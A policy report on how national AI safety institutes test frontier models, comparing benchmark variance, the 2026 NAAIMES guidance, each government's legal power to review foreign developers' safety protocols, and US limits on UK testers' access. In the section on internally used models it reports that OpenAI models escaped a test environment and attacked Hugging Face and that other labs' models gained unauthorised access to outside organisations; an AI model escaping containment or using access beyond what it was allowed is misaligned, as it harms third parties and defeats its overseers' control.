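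An agent can also appear safe because it is not capable enough to complete a harmful task. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks unfinished because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

The other part, led by the UK, tested hacking. The UK institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the AI Office's participation. The testers gave two openly released models, called E and F in the report, the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. They started from shared settings, with ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time.

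The choice of benchmark mattered most. Model E solved about two thirds of the Intercode tasks and about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, so two institutes that each reported a "hacking score" from a different benchmark would seem to be describing different models. Some settings mattered less than the members had expected. Two alternative prompts lowered average scores on Intercode by up to six points, but the effect was not statistically significant. When the testers removed the Python tool, the agents usually ran Python from the command line instead, which used many more tokens.

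When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because its other settings already ruled out the most improbable words. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models' names when describing this result.) In the fraud tests, the Korean institute tried eleven temperatures on another model and found no significant difference. Institutes therefore cannot assume that an agreed temperature will affect every model in the same way.

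Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. Seah and colleagues found signs of missing files, timeouts and similar problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that had corrected the mistake would probably have reported a better score for the same model.

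The hacking tests show how settings change a score, but they are less informative about how much results differ between institutes. This is because the members pooled their data, and their preferred statistical model has no term for which institute ran a test. Of the three exercises, only the 2024 pilot compared several institutes' scores on the same tasks.

### How much of a difference is chance

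Two institutes can use identical methods and still get different scores if they draw different tasks. Suppose each takes 100 tasks from the same large pool, and the model solves 40% of one set and 50% of the other. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies with the tasks drawn. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or about 4.9 points for one institute and 5 for the other. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 4.9² + 5², or about 7 points. A 95% interval for the 10-point gap extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly −4 to 24 points. Because the interval includes zero, the whole gap could be due to chance.

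Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that solves more than 45% of such tasks. One institute would pass the model and the other would fail it, even though neither made a mistake. With 1,000 tasks each, the interval would narrow to about 10 ± 4 points. Chance would no longer be a good explanation, and the institutes would need to look for a difference in method, as they did with GSM8K.

Institutes could prevent some of these conflicts by passing a model only if the whole interval around its score lies below the limit. A score of 40% on 100 tasks has an interval of about 30% to 50%, so neither institute would pass the model without running more tasks. This rule would be safer, but it would delay models that are in fact below the limit.

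Sets of agent tasks are often small. If two institutes each used a different set of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, their scores in this range would have to differ by about 22 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Using the same 40 tasks would remove the variation from task selection but not the considerable variation between attempts at the same task. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in the agent exercise, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so running ten reduced it little further.

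Institutes can at least publish the uncertainty in their results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by the Canadian institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. A NIST report, NIST AI 800-3, applies more elaborate statistical methods to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases these methods estimated the uncertainty more precisely than the usual ones.

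### The July 2026 guidance

The Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, turned some of these lessons into its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, and it follows the order of their work, from choosing a purpose to finding faults in the results.

Under the NAAIMES guidance, evaluators should always grade answers by the same criteria, but they need not always use the same prompt. If the aim is to learn the most a model can do, a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The US and UK institutes could therefore still have reached different scores on SQuAD2.0 under this guidance, but they would have had to state their purpose and record each change they made to the prompt, so that a reader could see why the scores differed.

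NAAIMES also warns against tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score, because the prompt may then fit those questions unusually well. As a rule of thumb, it suggests trying ideas on two to five items, tuning on 70% to 80% of the rest and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. An institute that began with 100 tasks would then report a score on only about 20 to 30 of them. If each institute scored 25 tasks, the interval in the earlier example would widen to about 10 ± 27 points.

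Evaluators should record the model version, provider, sampling settings, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, and keep full logs. They should also check a language-model judge against human graders on a sample of answers. NAAIMES has them compare early results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large gaps, to catch problems with how the model is being served. This might have exposed Singapore's problem with GSM8K sooner. But an institute that looked for faults only when its score was lower than the developer's would gradually lose its independence.

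Much of the guidance is based on American work. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US institute released the first public draft of a voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES took its main design principles from the draft and refers readers to it for detail on almost every step. The NAAIMES guidance adds more on elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation, but leaves out the interpretation of results. In July it still linked to the January draft, so the two could differ if NIST changes its text.

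Neither document sets a common test that every institute must run, and a later NIST draft allows even more customisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft, NIST AI 200-2, published in August, as a method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on uniform ones. Such evaluations may suit a hospital or bank checking whether a product fits its needs, but an institute in another country would find it harder to compare their results with its own.

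### What institutes should tell each other

A second institute can check a result only if it knows enough about the test. The Canadian paper recommends that evaluators disclose by default the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty of the result and any conflict of interest. They should withhold material that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. They should also keep many test questions private, since developers may otherwise train later models on them, deliberately or not.

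Secrecy of this kind makes a test more trustworthy but harder to reproduce. To address this, ISED's paper suggests that the public would get a general description, the developer would get detailed findings it could use to fix weaknesses, and trusted bodies such as the Network's members could receive sensitive material under controls. One institute could then rerun another's private test if both governments allowed the transfer. The paper is advice, however, and creates no duty to share. According to the AI Security Institute, members had also failed to agree in San Diego on how flexible a common report template should be.

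UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision that a test will inform, run light tests, and go deeper only if these show something. Two institutes following this advice could test the same model to different depths because their governments face different decisions. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators also need to test applications, because people mostly use models through them. A result for a model may not hold once a company has added its own instructions, data and tools.

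### Agents and safeguards

The July guidance excludes most of the tests that matter for severe risks. NAAIMES left out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, expert assessments, trials with human users, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Many of the guidance's practices still apply to agents, but it refers evaluators to other sources for the design of the software around the model and the sealed environment it works in, the parts that caused trouble in the 2025 exercise.

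The Network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI. The 2025 exercise produced three provisional suggestions: trying out settings on a few tasks first, setting the token limit above the point where more tokens help, and making sure that every task can be solved. The advice on token limits will need regular revision. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference with Models E and F, but Seah and colleagues cautioned that a more capable model might use the extra tokens. An institute that kept an old limit could then miss a dangerous ability that another institute found with a higher one.

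Safeguard tests are further from a common method. Their results depend heavily on the attacker's skill and time, so an attack may fail only because the team lacked one or the other. A successful attack is firmer evidence, but the institute that found it has good reason to keep it secret. Another institute could repeat the test only if the first shared the attack, and by then the developer might have blocked it.

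## Which government can review a foreign developer's protocols

An institute can test a model with access to the model alone, but to review a safety protocol it also needs records that developers normally keep private, such as internal test results, incident reports and the reasons for setting a threshold at a particular level. A developer may share these voluntarily, but if it refuses, only a government with the legal authority to demand them can get them.

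### Four grounds for authority

A government can base its authority on where the developer has its headquarters, where it offers the model, where the weights or computers are, or on the developer's consent. Several of these often apply at once.

The government of the country where a developer has its headquarters, or home government, could demand more than any other government because the company's staff, files and bank accounts are within its jurisdiction. If the legislature granted them the powers, officials could search the company's offices, question engineers under oath, copy internal test results, get a court order to stop a training run, and seize assets to collect a fine.

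A host government, meaning one in a country where a foreign developer offers its model, can attach conditions to the sale. It can ask for the same documents and punish a refusal with a fine or by closing its market. The threat is stronger when the market is large. A developer will do a lot of paperwork to keep selling to 450 million people in the European Union, but it might leave a country of five million. That government would then have no leverage over the developer, and its residents could still be harmed if someone abroad used the model in an attack.

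Some countries host the computers that run a foreign developer's models, but not its headquarters or many of its customers. If an American developer ran its model in a Norwegian data centre, Norway could pass a law allowing it to inspect the building, demand records from its operator and, at the extreme, switch off or seize the computers. Inspectors could check the physical security of the weights, which is part of most protocols. They would find little about capability thresholds, because that evidence would be at headquarters. The developer could also move its work elsewhere.

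A reviewer that relies on consent can see whatever the developer agrees to show, such as the internal documents that Anthropic gave the British and American institutes in 2025. That may be more than a statute would require. But if the developer refuses, the reviewer can only criticise it or end the cooperation.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union bases its authority on the sale of models. Its AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). General-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce severe risks.

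A provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for the AI Office and answers the office's questions. It must end the arrangement if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. Providers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

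The AI Office can therefore send its requests to a representative in Europe, though the representative may be a small specialist firm that has never had access to the model. The office cannot turn to a local reseller instead because, as the law firm Freshfields points out, the Act's importer and distributor roles apply only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models.

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, in increasing order of force: requesting information, evaluating the model and requesting measures. The information request is the most useful for reviewing a protocol because it can cover the protocol itself, internal test results and other evidence of compliance.

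Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before demanding access to the model, the office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. This dialogue could amount to a review of the provider's safety protocol.

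The Act gives few details of what access to a model means. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the possibilities, which include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the provider turn off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't collect the test questions. If outside experts carry out the evaluation, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

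Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

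Such a decision would come close to approving part of a protocol, because it would turn a developer's own promises into legal duties, much as Braithwaite proposed for company rules in 1982. It would still differ from full approval, because the Commission would settle a particular concern rather than judge the whole protocol, and a developer does not need such a decision before it sells a model.

A provider that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Christoph put 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. These restrictions apply only in the Union, so the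 Commission cannot order an American developer to stop selling in the United States.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in Europe. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests, covering security, independent external testing and monitoring after release.

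The European Commission prefers to begin with informal technical dialogue with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Staffing is one practical reason. A Commission official said the AI safety team has 38 people and the regulation and compliance team has 34, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

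### Testing without compulsion in the United Kingdom

The UK institute has no power to demand a model or a document. It can read published protocols and test products on public sale, but it must ask developers for anything else. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. Even with perfect access, the institute could find a serious flaw in a protocol and be unable to make the developer fix it.

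Developers have cooperated partly because the institute is useful to them. But their cooperation can also depend on a third party. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access resumed after 17 days.

The government has since proposed some compulsory powers in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October. Smith (2026), in a critical comment piece titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the amendment as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. A foreign developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre in Britain used its model.

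The government presented the amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that industry consultation would follow, as would secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. A month after the amendment, Britain still had no statutory right of access, so the institute's reviews continue to depend on developers' consent.

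Even if the government gets these powers, it may not be able to share everything it learns. Telecompaper reported a commitment to share information internationally under the bill only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to the Network but to none of these groups.

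### Voluntary access in the United States

Most of the leading closed-model developers are based in the United States, so its federal government could have the fullest powers of review. But it has chosen to rely mainly on the US institute's agreements with developers, including those renegotiated by May 2026. These also cover research and evaluations after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. They give the institute no say over whether a company's protocol is adequate.

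President Trump added a second voluntary route in June. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask whether an unfinished model qualified, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that would use it first.

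Access would last up to 30 days before the developer's planned release of the model to those other partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The order covers models' cyber capabilities and does not mention developers' safety protocols. Agencies cannot use this part of the order to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

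In practice, a request from a home government can be hard to refuse. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. Two weeks earlier, the administration had used an export control directive against Anthropic, so OpenAI knew the government had other ways to restrict a model. OpenAI sent the government a list of the first customers and received feedback on it, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a WIRED article reposted by the University of Georgia. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

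Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, but the date passed without a public announcement. Three days later, officials met the major developers. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would cover only closed models, which users cannot download. This would exclude open models from Meta, Nvidia and Chinese developers. Both this report and GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* rely on anonymous sources, so the limit is less certain than the text of the order. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, objected that the United States still had no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating models' security.

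### American states, South Korea and China

Some American states have passed the kind of binding rules that the federal government has avoided. South Korea and China have laws that apply to foreign companies too.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the authorities receive | Main sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers above a computing threshold, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published protocol, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
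| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published protocol and incident reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies whose AI affects Korean users or the Korean market; large foreign ones need a local representative | Results of safety measures for the largest models, and documents during an investigation | Orders to correct or stop a breach; fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
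| China's interim measures on generative AI | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | A security assessment and registration, for services that could influence public opinion | Suspension, or blocking of a foreign service |

California and New York set their thresholds by computing power and revenue, not by the location of a company's headquarters, so in principle a large foreign developer doing business there would also have to publish a protocol. Neither law requires the protocol to be approved before a model is released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that Illinois legislation can also be triggered by the development of a model and relies partly on yearly third-party audits.

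South Korea can require a foreign company to answer its questions, but the maximum fine is trivial for a leading developer, and the government has promised a grace period before it imposes any. An order to stop would be a more serious threat. China's system is the closest of these to a licence, because a covered service must register before its launch. But its security assessments mostly concern the content a model produces, and the measures exclude research and development not open to the public in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so Beijing has no occasion to ask for their protocols under the measures.

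### A closed American model sold in London and Paris

Suppose a Californian developer sells access to a closed model over the internet. Its customers include companies in London and Paris, but the weights stay on computers in the United States.

The AI Office in Brussels could demand the developer's protocol, while the French institute in Paris could only ask for it. The office would write to the developer's representative for the protocol and the evidence behind it, such as trials of how much the model helps novices make a pathogen. If the answers were poor, the office could open a dialogue and then demand access to a version of the model without safeguards. The Commission could eventually restrict the model in all 27 member states, or fine the developer for withholding the evidence.

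The UK institute would ask for the same material under any agreement it had with the developer. It might get an answer sooner than Brussels would, since it has worked with the main American companies for years. If the developer refused, it could still sell its product in the UK. The institute could still test the public product as an ordinary customer if the terms of service allowed it. But if the product refused a dangerous request, the testers might not know whether the model had refused or a separate filter had blocked the request, and a protocol may depend on which it was.

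The UK institute could not simply obtain the developer's documents from the European Commission. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but the UK institute is not a regulator. The easiest solution would be for the developer to send both reviewers the same documents.

The US government might have tested the model before the British or French government did, but only if the developer agreed. California could sue if the developer had failed to publish a protocol or had broken the one it published. British and French officials could read the published protocol, but it would lack much of the evidence they need.

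### A Chinese model with downloadable weights

A Chinese developer that publishes its weights gives up control over who tests the model. Any institute with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model without the developer's permission, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

Testing the model would not show how the developer decided to publish it, because the weights contain no record of which dangerous abilities the company tested for, what threshold it set, whether early results alarmed anyone, or who approved the release. An institute might find that the model can plan an attack on a company network and still not know whether the developer missed this ability or found it and published anyway. Missing it would be a fault in the protocol's tests, while publishing anyway would be a fault in its thresholds or in how the company followed them.

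The European Union could demand these records if the developer had placed the model on its market. The exemption for open-source models does not cover those that pose systemic risk, so the developer of such a model would need a representative and have to answer the AI Office. Collecting a fine would be harder if the company had no property in Europe. An order to withdraw the model might also achieve little, since thousands of people could already have copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called such models easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

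At that point, the location of the computers matters more. A government cannot recall every copy, but it could regulate cloud companies that run the model on its territory, or hospitals and banks that use it. Such rules could limit the harm without giving anyone access to the developer's protocol.

The British government and the US federal government could ask the developer for its evidence, but neither has a general power to require an answer. The American review reportedly excludes open models, so it would not cover this one. China could demand a great deal from a company in its territory, but foreign institutes would see the results only if the Chinese government or the developer chose to share them.

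### A model used only inside its American developer

Some of the most capable models never go on sale, or stay inside the company for months before release, but they can still cause harm outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Google reported a similar case in September.

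The European Union's authority is weakest before a model goes on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and Huxiu's commentary calls this a structural gap. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, saw no clear consensus on the question, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on a market.

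The disagreement matters less if the developer later sells the model or something built from it, because the Commission can then treat the earlier testing as part of the life of a product on the European market. That argument is much weaker if the developer sells neither.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had already sent documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Lawyers cited in Constantin's article argue that the research exemption puts the testing outside the office's authority. But both companies sell other models in Europe, and the office can ask about the protocols that govern those. If a company uses one protocol for all its models,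 reviewing it would also reveal much about how the company handles internal ones.

Closing the European market would be an awkward sanction if the model isn't available there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. Pandit suggested that regulators specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

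American authorities have the stronger claim to jurisdiction but few powers designed for this case. A developer can invite the US institute to test an internal model. Under the June order, it can also ask whether a model in development counts as a covered model, but the 30-day access period runs up to a planned release, so there is no date to set the period for a model with no planned release. California comes closest to a regular check because it requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though a reviewer would want much more evidence than a summary. The committee in London listed controls on internal use and training among the powers that Britain lacks.

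### Home review or host review

The main argument for leaving review to the home government is that it has better access. American officials can visit a Californian laboratory, and some are cleared to see classified information that they could not share with most foreign institutes. The hacking benchmark under the June order, for example, is classified. A home government could also enforce its conclusions against a model that has no customers, by stopping a training run or an unsafe test, whereas a host government usually has to wait until the developer wants to sell something. One thorough review would also spare the developer from answering the same questions in a dozen countries.

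These advantages depend on whether the home government uses its position. Federal review in the United States is voluntary, and the June order focuses mainly on hacking, so foreign governments could be left without answers about biological risks. The home country also gets most of the jobs, taxes and strategic benefits from a successful developer, while some of any harm may occur abroad. President Trump has said that restrictions should not let China overtake the United States. That is a legitimate concern for an American president, but a British patient whose hospital has lost its computer systems in an attack might weigh the risks differently.

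Host governments answer to the people who would be harmed if a foreign developer's protocols failed. French voters can vote out their own government, but not an American official who accepted too high a threshold. A host reviewer may also examine what the home reviewer neglects, such as how safeguards work in French or whether a model could disrupt the local electricity grid.

Yet blocking a model does not protect the country from its effects, because someone elsewhere can use it to attack the same hospital. The country would also lose the ability to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own software. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction, but the UK institute has no power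 to hold up a release, so the British delays must have other causes, such as different laws or the companies' own priorities.

Enforcement against a powerful country's companies also carries political risk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, Trump accused the Union of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

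Supporters of host review can reply that review by a government with a large market may improve safety everywhere. If the European Union persuades a developer to strengthen its protocol, the developer will often find it simpler to apply the change worldwide than to run two versions. This is a good argument for review by the EU, but a weaker one for review by a single medium-sized country. Kenya has no leading developer, and its market is too small for it to pressure one by threatening to restrict access, so it would have to depend on a developer's consent or on another government's review.

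## When a developer's home government restricts foreign reviewers' access

A foreign institute that cannot demand a model needs the developer's agreement to get it, and events in 2026 showed that this might not be enough. In June the US government barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had examined them. Companies and officials have publicly confirmed some of these events, but accounts of others rest on unnamed sources.

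### The June export-control directive

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

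Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

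The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

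The UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, alongside the US government and private organisations. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for testers from allied governments.

The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that these partners were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. The letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

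Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI.

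Lutnick's decisions resembled approvals, because Anthropic could legally supply the models only if an official judged its safeguards adequate. But the department published no criteria for that judgement, so a foreign government that wanted to rely on it would have had little more than Lutnick's word.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

While the Anthropic controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The source said the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

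The Information first reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Gold repeated this detail in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Altman was milder in public, writing on X that the process was not quite what OpenAI considered optimal. A White House official would say only that the administration was working with developers on shared approaches.

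Gold also found that companies were unsure who was in charge, because the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic and the White House had approached OpenAI. A foreign institute seeking an exception would have faced the same confusion.

In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government would also control who joined the developers' restricted-access programmes. Anthropic offered its Mythos models to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies would need explicit approval for their lists of partners, according to the report, which The Next Web summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government gave "approvals for AI releases" and called participation voluntary.

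Both accounts could be accurate if no law required approval but companies thought it unwise to proceed without it. Either way, the reported control did not immediately shut out the British testers, who were working with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late July.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute had not had access.

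Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. Fable was on general sale, so the institute could have tried it like any other customer, though Fable's safeguards would have hidden much of what the model could do.

Anthropic did not explain the omission. Its announcement said that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. This suggests the government had some influence, but it does not show that officials told Anthropic to exclude the UK institute. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*), but the UK institute had still been able to test it.

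A security incident at the institute in July may also have contributed. Afterwards the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. Neither has given this as the reason, and the institute was still doing other work. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, before that model's release.

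On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither government is known to have published the request.

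The administration official said the policy exists "because they're American companies" and that the United States had followed it with every new frontier model. That claim could be true even though the British tested GPT-6 Astra, because American agencies may have finished reviewing the model first. Outsiders cannot check this without the dates of the American reviews.

The request came too late to protect the usual testing period for some models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered these models. If so, they were already on sale when the public learned that British officials were supposed to get access later.

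### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give the UK institute early access without going against the administration's wishes. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Butcher (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026) relayed the Telegraph's explanation that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, and its report that the renewed access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

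Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days from the Politico report to the Telegraph report. The White House must have made its request before the first report and may have withdrawn it before the second. Mythos 5.1 was released 23 days before the Politico report, so the institute had already missed at least one testing period by then. The time from that release to the reported reversal was 40 days.

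The reversal removed an obstacle but did not require any developer to share a model. It also came too late to restore the institute's access in the weeks before Mythos 5.1's release, when its findings might have changed the safeguards.

### Which models the institutes could test

The UK institute's access varied from model to model, even within the same month.

| Model | UK institute's access | How this is known |
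| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested; results published in April | Institute's publication |
| Fable 5 | Tested the safeguards before launch | Anthropic's statement |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing both in late July | Institute's publication |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | Cabinet Office statement |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not tested before release | Press report, then the institute's director |
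| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld until American review | Unnamed officials |
| Models released in November | Unknown | No public statement known |

In mid-November the AI Security Institute's list of publications had no entry for any model released that month. This is weak evidence that the institute had not tested them, because the list also has no separate evaluation of Fable 5, which Anthropic has said the institute helped to test, and the results for GPT-6 Astra came out some weeks after the model did.

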